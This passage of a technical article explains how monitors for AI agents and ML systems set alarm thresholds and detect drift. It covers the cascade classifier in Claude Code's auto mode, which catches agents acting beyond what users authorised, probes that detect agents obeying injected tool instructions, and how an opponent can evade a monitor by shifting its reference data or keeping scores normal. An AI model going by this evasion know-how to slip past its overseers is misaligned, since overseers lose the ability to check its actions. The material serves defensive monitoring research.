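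The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. In the driving simulator described earlier, one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can usually continue after an alarm. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another way. The session stops for a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The monitor blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if false alarms were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once.

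An alarm per step makes sense when the system can easily block a single action, and one per task is better when a person must read the whole record after each alarm. A monitor can also add up weak evidence across steps, which helps it detect gradual changes.

### How many normal cases a threshold needs

Operators choose the threshold using calibration data, a set of normal cases kept separate from those used to build the monitor. If the set contains too few cases, the real false-alarm rate could be much higher than estimated.

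Suppose they set the threshold at the highest score among 59 independent normal cases. If more than 5% of all normal cases scored above some level, the chance that none of the 59 did would be less than $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general, certifying a maximum rate $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

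normal cases. At 95% confidence, this gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The number says nothing about how many bad cases the monitor will catch.

A threshold set with the minimum number of cases also tends to be well above the one that would give a 5% false alarm rate. On average, only 1 in 60 new normal scores, or 1.7%, exceeds the highest of 59. At that false alarm rate, the monitor with an AUROC of 80% detects about 17% of shifted inputs, compared with 32% at a rate of exactly 5%. With 372 normal cases, the operators could certify the twelfth-highest score as the threshold instead, and the monitor would detect about 25%.

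Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, in which the false-alarm rate stays below 5% on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected. This requires only 19 calibration cases. But an operator has just one calibration set, and with 19 cases there is a 38% chance that the actual rate is above 5%.

### Four tests of complete alarm rules

Gao applied this kind of certificate to probes in four settings, comparing monitors that use only the visible text with monitors that also use a language model's activations:

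- **Models Under Pressure:** does a request involve high stakes?
- **LASR:** will Llama-3.2-3B refuse a request? The monitor decides before the model writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** will an agent carry out a malicious instruction hidden in the result of a tool it used?
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** will an agent that works in a web browser fail at its task?

The table gives the AUROC of the combined monitors, and detection rates at thresholds certified for at most 5% and 10% false alarms:

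| Setting | AUROC, combined | 5%, text only | 5%, combined | 10%, text only | 10%, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 95.7% | 37.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 93.5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 79.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 87.1% | – | – | – | – |

Internal signals clearly helped in the first two settings. On Models Under Pressure, they raised detection by 26 percentage points at the 5% threshold, although the gain at 10% could be due to chance. On LASR, the gains were smaller but held at both thresholds. Some LASR test requests appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, the gain at the 5% threshold was still 8 points. But neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao set as the minimum for a useful alarm.

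On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as caught if any unsafe attempt set off the alarm, and as a false alarm if any safe attempt did, so a case with both kinds of attempt could count as both. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 92% on individual attempts. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at its 5% threshold and four at its 10% threshold. The AUROC was computed over attempts and the detection rate over cases, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would expect the alarm to work well.

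The text-only monitor caught a much smaller share of unsafe cases when each case had more attempts. At the 5% threshold, it caught 5 of 14 with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. More attempts give a safe case more chances to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. Gao made this comparison afterwards, and the samples are small.

The 10% threshold instead produced too many false alarms. The main activation monitor flagged 18.7% of the 75 normal test cases, and the combined monitor flagged 20%. For the activation monitor, the chance of so many false alarms would be about 0.2% if the test cases came from the same distribution as the 100 calibration cases. The two sets probably differed, even though they came from the same benchmark.

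ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold. The rule in that situation was to raise no alarms, so the false-alarm rate was zero. Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

Gao also tried training the LASR probe to rank well only in the range below 10% false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This is a reason to compare probes at the intended threshold, but the training method isn't yet reliable, because a version aimed at 5% made detection much worse.

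The paper lists several limitations. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, two short of the planned minimum, and covered one type of attack. Both agent tests used activations from one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Gao had already seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks, so those tests are less independent. None of the tests measured the cost of human review or included attackers who adapt to the monitor. The failures therefore don't show that activation monitors fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim otherwise.

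### When the normal data change

A certificate holds only while new normal cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on a different distribution, prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on 200 real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms, so more curated prompts wouldn't have fixed the problem.

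Recalibrating on real traffic brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to 3–5%, but its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 97% to 57%. The earlier 97% was partly the result of a threshold that was too low for real users.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that DonkeyRail, a public monitor for agents that exchange emails, both missed attacks and raised false alarms. DonkeyRail flags replies that closely resemble the documents an agent has retrieved, because a malicious instruction may spread by getting agents to copy it. At the default threshold, it missed 8 of 19 replies that passed on a working malicious instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, mostly where the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

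Xiao then raised the threshold until none of 192 legitimate calibration replies set off an alarm. On requests with new templates, the monitor still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies and caught only 1 of the 19 bad ones. When a different language model wrote the replies, it flagged 69 of 192. The calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template behave alike, the calibration set is closer to 24 independent cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate.

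Operators can watch for this problem without labelling anything. When only 0.1% of tasks are shifted, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate starts flagging 15% of tasks, either the normal traffic has changed or attacks have surged, and checking a sample of the alarms should show which.

Changing the monitor also requires a new threshold and can change which attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the suffix attack to MTK's reference bank and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, another open model, the same change didn't improve detection of the suffix attack, and average detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%.

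### One threshold or several

A single threshold can produce far more false alarms on some kinds of task than on others. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of normal cases at the 5% threshold. All of these false alarms were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14%. Separate thresholds for each kind of task would avoid this.

Separate thresholds for each group need more data, though. Certifying a 5% limit for each of four groups takes 59 normal cases per group, or 236 in total. If the operators want 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once, a standard correction raises this to 86 per group, or 344 in total. Rare groups may never provide that many, and a threshold based on a few cases could be worse than a shared one.

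The same choice arises for the steps of a task, since a score may naturally rise or fall as a conversation gets longer. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their single threshold and leave separate thresholds for each step to future work. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in multi-agent systems, sets a threshold for each step using scores from successful runs. Fewer runs reach the later steps, so once fewer than 20 remain, it keeps using the last threshold based on at least 20. It offers no guarantee about false alarms, because the runs come from the monitor's training data. Even if false alarms were limited to 5% at each step, the chance of at least one during the run could be higher.

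For most systems, it seems reasonable to start with one threshold per task, report false alarms by group, and add separate thresholds only for large groups that clearly differ.

### Sending cases to a stronger monitor

Operators can also use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and sends some cases to a slower, more accurate one. The Gemini probes worked this way, and Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cascade kept most of the larger model's performance while using little more compute than the probe.

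Claude Code uses a cascade to decide which actions to block. The first stage is a language model that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised:

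| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the unauthorised actions that the first stage had caught. The sample had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

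If a second stage worked equally well on the 100,000 tasks in the first example, it would cut the 5,000 false alarms to about 235 and keep 29 of the 32 correct ones. About one alarm in nine would then be real, instead of one in 155. But the second stage can't catch the 68 shifted tasks that the first monitor never flagged. Lowering the first threshold to allow a 20% false alarm rate would flag 64 of the 100 shifted tasks, but the stronger monitor would then have to check a fifth of all tasks.

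Passing cases from a lightweight monitor to a stronger model when the monitor's score is uncertain works badly for subtle shifts, which often get a confidently normal score. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to damage a car. The probe scored the request as low-stakes with high confidence, so a rule based on uncertainty didn't pass it on, although the stronger model would have classified it correctly. The rule also passed on a medical note that the probe had classified correctly and the stronger model got wrong.

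Their remedy is a second probe that predicts how much the stronger model would improve the answer. During training, its target is

$$v = P_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and each term is the probability that one of the monitors gives it. The cascade passes on an input if the predicted $v$ exceeds a threshold, which the team sets so that, with 90% confidence, the share of inputs passed on stays within a budget. With a budget of 35%, AUROC was 4 points higher than with the uncertainty rule, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher. The second probe learned from labelled examples of the same four kinds of data used in the test, so it may not recognise the first probe's confident mistakes on a new kind of input. The tests also used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, and so say little about performance when bad cases are rare.

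A person often makes the final check, and their detection rate depends on how many cases they have to read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions, one of which had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Reviewers of real alarms may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and saw every permission request, not just those a monitor had flagged. Still, a threshold that sends people thousands of false alarms will probably also make them miss some real ones.

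## Detecting gradual and adversarial drift

Drift is a shift that builds up over many steps or days. Dust settling on a camera lens, for example, makes each photograph a little duller than the last. A monitor that judges each input alone can miss this because no single photograph looks unusual.

In the earlier example with 768 directions, a small shift raised the anomaly score by 9. The standard deviation of a single score was 39, so the rise was only 0.23 standard deviations and the monitor missed most of the shifted inputs. The average of 1,000 scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the same rise is more than seven standard deviations, and anyone who plotted the average would notice it.

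### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Factory engineers met this problem long before AI. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement left set limits, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, say can be unacceptably slow for small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one measurement to the next. For a monitor, it works like this:

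1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of the anomaly score on normal data. Express each new score as $x_n$, the number of standard deviations above that mean.
2. Choose the size of shift to look for, $\delta$ standard deviations.
3. For each new score, compute the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the score is with the shift than without it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this is

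$$\ell(x_n) = \delta\left(x_n - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

4. Add it to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

5. Raise an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

With $\delta = 0.23$, a score of 1.2 adds 0.25 to the total. If the next score is −0.5, the total falls to 0.11. A score of −0.8 after that would take it below zero, so it resets to zero. On normal data the total falls by an average of 0.026 per step and stays near zero. After the shift it rises by an average of 0.026 per step until it crosses the threshold.

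Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a formula for the average delay:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the long-run rate of false alarms per step, and $D$ is the average evidence per step after the change, which is $\delta^2/2$ for normally distributed scores. For one false alarm in 10,000 steps, $\ln(10{,}000)$ is 9.21, and a shift of 0.23 gives a $D$ of 0.0265. The delay is therefore about 350 steps. The next table compares this with a rule that judges each input alone and has the same rate of false alarms:

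| Shift (standard deviations) | Average delay, each input alone | Average delay, CUSUM tuned to the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 1,840 |
| 0.23 | 4,100 | 350 |
| 1 | 305 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

CUSUM helps most with small shifts. The simpler rule does almost as well on large ones, and Xie's team notes that it has the best chance of raising an alarm at the moment of the change, so it makes sense to run both.

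The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and here it overestimates their rate. With the threshold at 9.21, a closer approximation gives about one false alarm in 500,000 steps. Lowering the threshold to about 5.3 raises the rate to one in 10,000 and cuts the average detection delay to about 175 steps. The time between false alarms varies a lot, so at this lower threshold the chance of one within the first 10,000 steps is about 63%.

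Detection delays in single runs vary just as much. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations at step 500, far too little to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 steps later, while a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at step 112. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's example, a related algorithm took about 500 steps to detect a shift of the same size. By the closer approximation, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 250 steps and a false alarm about every 1,000 steps, so detecting the change in 60 steps was lucky.

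CUSUM is fast, but it needs a guess, $\delta$, about the size of the shift. If the real shift is less than half of $\delta$, the total still tends to fall, and CUSUM may run for a very long time without an alarm. Operators can run several versions with different values of $\delta$, but this causes more false alarms or requires higher thresholds.

The procedure also assumes a sudden change, but it works reasonably well for a gradual one. Suppose the average score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.23 standard deviations starts to accumulate evidence after about 115 steps and reaches a threshold of 9.21 after about 400, when the average has risen by about 0.4 standard deviations.

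CUSUM has strong theory behind it. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed measuring false alarms by the average time until the first one, and detection delay by its worst case. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he showed that CUSUM's delay approaches the minimum possible as false alarms become rarer. Later work found that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. These results assume independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, which an operator rarely has.

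### Correlated steps

Successive video frames resemble each other, and so do successive messages in a conversation, so each one adds less new information than an independent input would. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of $\rho$, which fades geometrically with distance. The number of steps needed then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 350 steps become about 1,050. With 0.9, they become about 6,600.

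False alarms are the more urgent problem. If one harmless cause raises ten scores in a row, ordinary CUSUM counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 and the threshold still at 9.21, false alarms come roughly every 2,000 steps instead of every 500,000.

One remedy is to subtract the part of each score that can be predicted from the previous one, and run CUSUM on the remainder. Another is to set the threshold using long recordings of normal operation, or whole tasks when monitoring an agent. Veeravalli and Banerjee also cite procedures for dependent data that detect changes with close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare, but these require a good model of the dependence.

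### Comparing batches

CUSUM tracks a single number, so it can miss drift that changes the data without raising that number. A two-sample test instead compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of normal ones and estimates how likely the difference between them would be if both came from the same source.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested many versions of this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They applied ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class, and varied the number of new images from 10 to 10,000. The best version overall used an ordinary classifier:

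1. Run the normal and new images through the classifier and keep the softmax probabilities.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

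The share of tests that detected the shift depended heavily on its strength:

| Strength of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

With 10,000 images, the test detected small shifts about as often as it detected large ones with 20. Its detection rate for slight rotations, movements and zooms rose from 30% with 100 images to 93% with 10,000. But its rate for faint noise rose only from 3% to 10%, hardly better than the 5% expected from false alarms, probably because noise this faint barely changes the classifier's output.

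Batch tests are also weak when only a few inputs shift. If 10% of the new images had changed, the test detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. When every image had changed, the figures were 64% and 86%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect few inputs, and a simple calculation supports this. If one input in 100 shifts by 3 standard deviations, the average score rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a CUSUM tuned to that rise needs about 20,000 inputs to detect it. A rule that judges each input alone, with one false alarm per 10,000 inputs, catches a shifted input after about 420, so accumulating scores complements this kind of monitor but doesn't replace it.

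A team that repeats a 5% test on every daily batch should expect around 18 false alarms a year. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Rabanser and colleagues also used independent images in their experiments, and they leave streams with correlated steps as an open question.

With enough data, a batch test will also find differences that don't matter. Rabanser's team detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which should be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this didn't appear to harm the classifier. The team also detected a clear shift in photographs of objects taken from new angles, which the classifier handled well.

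The check for harm used a second classifier, trained to separate new images from normal ones. The images it most confidently classified as new were then labelled, and if the original classifier did badly on them, the shift was probably harmful. Only one image in every 100 to 1,000 needed a label. Because the labelled images are the most unusual ones, the check will tend to exaggerate the harm to the whole batch.

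### Tracking harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly. Their monitor ignores any shift that leaves the system's average loss, such as its error rate, within a stated tolerance:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed upper limit, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, such as 5 percentage points of error.
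2. On labelled normal data, compute $U$, an upper confidence bound on the average loss.
3. After each new labelled input, compute $L_t$, a lower confidence bound on the average loss since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

An ordinary confidence bound would not work in the third step, because each check is another chance for it to be wrong. In a simulation, a bound with a nominal error rate of 10% soon exceeded that rate when it was checked continuously. The method instead uses bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously. If the average loss never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, a level the operators choose. With a suitable bound, this holds even while the data keep drifting, as long as the inputs are independent.

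How visible a shift is can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean MNIST digits and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Of the corruptions they tried, such as blur and a zigzag drawn across the digit, only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. On CIFAR-10, they tested a system that outputs a set of possible labels, and they allowed the rate at which the set omits the correct label to rise by 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently pushed the rate past that limit.

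The method's main drawback is that it needs true labels. A hospital may learn the correct diagnosis weeks later, and an operator may never learn that a chatbot gave harmful advice. The method works with late labels, but its alarms also come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for the same kind of rise in average loss, also with a limit on false alarms. In statistics, "prediction-powered" methods supplement a small number of true labels with labels predicted by a model, which could reduce the number of true labels such monitoring needs.

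The test also reacts more slowly after a long good record, because it averages the loss over the whole period. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate for 10,000 inputs, and the rate then jumps to 25%. If the test tolerates a rise of 5 points, the overall average takes about 3,300 more inputs to pass 10%, and allowing for uncertainty adds to the delay. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. By a result of Lorden's, the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ steps, but the chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer limited. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related method and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger. Subtle harm therefore still takes longer to detect, though even a large change no longer causes an alarm if it is harmless.

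### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale looks for any change in the data, like a two-sample test, but allows continuous checking. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard procedure before extending it:

1. Give each input a score for how strange it is. This can be an anomaly score or, if labels are available, the size of the prediction error.
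2. Compute a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. Ties are broken at random.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet on the next p-value. After seeing $p$, multiply the wealth by

$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold $c$.

Setting $\epsilon$ to −1 bets on small p-values, which mean strange inputs. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Setting $\epsilon$ to +1 bets on large p-values, and setting it to 0 makes no bet.

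If the order of the data carries no information, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bet is fair. The chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $c$ is then at most $1/c$, so a threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. This bound holds for any score distribution, whereas the CUSUM formula assumed a normal one.

The choice of bets affects the delay. Suppose every score rises by 0.23 standard deviations, and the monitor compares each one with a large fixed reference. If the monitor starts betting on small p-values at the moment of the change, it reaches a wealth of 100 in about 200 steps. But the same bets lose wealth while nothing is wrong, and after 1,000 normal steps, recovering the losses would take about 2,000 more. Prinster's team therefore spreads the wealth over all three bets, including no bet, and moves some between them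 at each step. Another version, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the growth in wealth from every possible starting time. It guarantees an average of at least $c$ steps before a false alarm, and this weaker guarantee allows faster detection.

If the reference data includes all past inputs, it comes to include drifted inputs once a drift begins, so later drifted inputs look less unusual. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but a slow drift can take longer to detect.

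### WATCH, a weighted version

A standard martingale raises alarms for harmless changes too. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become younger on average, the model may work as well as before, because the training data included many young people. But the data have changed, so the standard martingale will eventually raise an alarm.

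WATCH reduces these alarms by giving more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs. For an input $x$, the ideal weight is proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the new data}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the reference data}}$$

A small classifier estimates this ratio during deployment by learning to separate new inputs from old ones. WATCH runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, and when it detects a change, it switches on the weighting. The second uses the prediction errors, so it needs labels. The combination suggests what has gone wrong:

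| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely cause | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A mild shift in the inputs, which the weights correct for | More young patients |
| High | Alarm | Inputs too unlike the reference data | Patients much older than in training |
| Low | Alarm | A change in how inputs relate to labels | A new microbe that is severe in children |

The guarantee is the same $1/c$ limit on false alarms, but it now assumes that the estimated weights are correct. An alarm can therefore mean that the weights are wrong. This is partly intended, because operators should know about a shift too large to correct for. Earlier versions of the paper left out a further condition, that the next observation may depend on which observations came before it but not on their order. The current version includes a counterexample with only three observations. The condition holds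 in the setting that WATCH was built for, so the experiments are still valid, but it could fail for an agent whose next step depends on what it did most recently.

One experiment changed the mix of people in a medical-spending survey after 500 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10, WATCH did not raise an alarm for slight brightening that set off the standard martingale, but it did when 70% of the images had the strongest brightening.

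A second comparison measured the average number of cases needed to detect a harmful change in how inputs relate to labels. The first two columns of figures are for methods with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for methods that allow one every 20,000 cases on average:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% | Harm tracking, 1% | WATCH, 1 in 20,000 | Harm tracking, 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
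| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes at least three times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Under the looser one, it was clearly faster on only one of the three datasets, although its running time grows much more slowly as cases accumulate. The standard martingale detected changes about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weighting reduces needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Harm tracking raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the intervals miss the right answer too often, while a martingale can react to any change in the size of the errors, including one that operators would tolerate.

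### The cost of updating the reference data

All these methods compare new data with a reference. Normal traffic also changes, so operators often update the reference to keep false alarms from increasing, but these updates can hide the drift.

Suppose the reference is a running average that moves 1% of the way to each new value, and the alarm sounds when a value is more than 3 standard deviations from it. If the values drift steadily by $v$ per step, with no random variation, the gap between value and reference grows until 1% of it equals $v$. The reference then moves as fast as the values do, and the gap settles at $100v$. Any drift slower than 0.03 standard deviations per step therefore never triggers the alarm, even though it can move the values by almost 30 standard deviations over 1,000 steps.

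Random variation makes drift near this limit easier to notice. At 0.01 standard deviations per step, the gap is 1 standard deviation, and the share of values above the upper alarm threshold rises from about 0.1% to 2.3%, which an operator who tracks the alarm rate would probably see. At 0.001 per step, the share rises only to about 0.2%, even though the values move by 10 standard deviations in 10,000 steps. A CUSUM with a fixed reference would detect this slower drift after about 400 steps.

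The three common policies fail in different ways:

| Reference | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Slow drift adds up until the monitor detects it | Legitimate changes cause more and more false alarms |
| Rolling | Adapts to seasons, new users and new products | Follows slow drift and treats it as normal |
| Human-approved | Adapts only to changes that someone has accepted | Takes staff time, and reviewers may approve many small steps |

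Human approval helps only if the reviewers see the total change. A reviewer who compares each month's data only with the previous month's could accept 12 shifts of half a standard deviation in the same direction, which add up to 6 standard deviations in a year. Reviewers should also compare the proposed reference with the original one, and investigate more fully when the total distance exceeds a set limit.

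A reasonable design for most systems keeps two references. A rolling reference can detect sudden changes without too many false alarms, and a fixed one measures how far the system has drifted since the last full test. When an alarm from the fixed reference turns out to be harmless, the team can approve a new version of that reference and keep the old one for comparison.

### An opponent who chooses the drift

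Unlike natural causes of drift, such as a dusty lens, an opponent may adapt to the monitor. If the monitor learns from recent traffic, an opponent who can send traffic can influence what it treats as normal. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much influence an opponent can have on a simple monitor that flags anything further than a fixed radius from the average of its past examples. They assumed the worst case, in which the opponent knows exactly how the monitor works and what it has learned.

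The bounds give the greatest displacement of the reference, in radii. Here $n$ is the number of examples in the reference at the start, $i$ is the number of inputs since then, and $\nu$ is the opponent's share of the traffic:

| Situation | Bound | Example with $n = 100$ and $i = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference keeps every example, opponent sends all new inputs | $\ln(1 + i/n)$ | 2.4 radii |
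| Reference size stays fixed, opponent sends all new inputs | $i/n$ | 10 radii |
| Reference size stays fixed, opponent sends a share $\nu$ | $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on average | 0.05 radii for a 5% share, 0.25 for 20% |

The second row is the moving-average example again, since 10 radii of 3 standard deviations make 30. Keeping every example is much safer, because moving the reference by 10 radii would then take about 2.2 million inputs instead of 1,000. But the reference would also adapt more and more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of updating. Different rules for discarding old examples don't solve the problem. Dropping one at random gives the same average displacement, and dropping the one most similar to the new example still let the displacement grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

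The third row is the most useful for defence because its bound doesn't grow with time. Ordinary traffic keeps pulling the reference back, so an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can't move it by more than about 5% of the radius on average.

Whether 5% of a radius matters depends on how close the dangerous inputs are to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov measured this distance for 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using real web traffic as the normal data. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an opponent would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of all traffic to move the reference far enough. In a simulation of one attack, the opponent failed with 14% of traffic and succeeded with 16%, which agrees well with the predicted 15.2%. An input far outside the boundary would require a much larger share, so a learning monitor is most exposed on the subtle cases it already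 handles worst.

Operators can draw several defences from these bounds:

- Limit how much any one account or source can contribute to the reference. A 5% share is expensive on a busy public website, but one user of a small internal tool may easily have it.
- Use a large reference. This slows the displacement, though it doesn't lower the final limit.
- Hold new data back before learning from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting it for a period such as 24 hours and checking the false-alarm rate first.
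- If false alarms rise above a set limit, stop the updates and restore an earlier, safe version of the reference.

The third bound assumes that the monitor always accepts normal inputs, and the last defence also covers the case where it doesn't. As the reference moves, the monitor starts to reject some normal inputs, which then no longer pull the reference back. In the web example, the normal false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and Kloft and Laskov found that limiting it to 0.5% was workable. With that limit and a 5% share, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

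These exact figures apply only to a monitor based on one average and a fixed radius. Modern monitors use richer features and several class averages, so their limits may be quite different. The advice to control who supplies the reference data should still apply to them.

A fixed reference prevents this kind of displacement, but an opponent may also alter the inputs. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool even strong near-OOD detectors.

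### Weak signals and missing signals

The detection delay is inversely proportional to $D$, the evidence that each step adds. If a shift moves the score only slightly, $D$ is small but positive, so enough steps will reveal the shift. Halving the size of the shift makes the delay about four times as long. This may be acceptable for a slowly failing camera, but if an agent is about to make one harmful payment, there may be no later steps from which to accumulate evidence.

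If the shift doesn't change the distribution of the scores, $D$ is zero, and collecting more data won't help detect it. In the earlier example of a classifier that uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, a million inputs with a strange $x_2$ produce the same scores as a million normal ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their batch tests have the same limit. They think such a shift is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't offer their tests as a defence against an attacker.

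An adversary who keeps the scores looking normal also keeps $D$ at or near zero. Replacing CUSUM with a martingale can't fix this if both use the same score. The monitor needs other evidence, such as different features, a separate sensor or the real outcomes of the system's decisions.

Random audits can find harmful cases regardless of their anomaly scores. If 1% of all cases are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers still have to recognise the harm, and if a problem affects only one case in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 cases for the same chance of including one.

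## Monitoring robots and software agents

A robot or software agent changes its own inputs with every action, unlike an image classifier, whose answer doesn't usually affect the next photograph it receives. This means one small mistake can lead to others. A run can also fail even when every step looks ordinary. Monitors therefore need to follow the sequence of steps, and the best signal depends on how the run goes wrong.

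### Ordinary steps that add up to a failure

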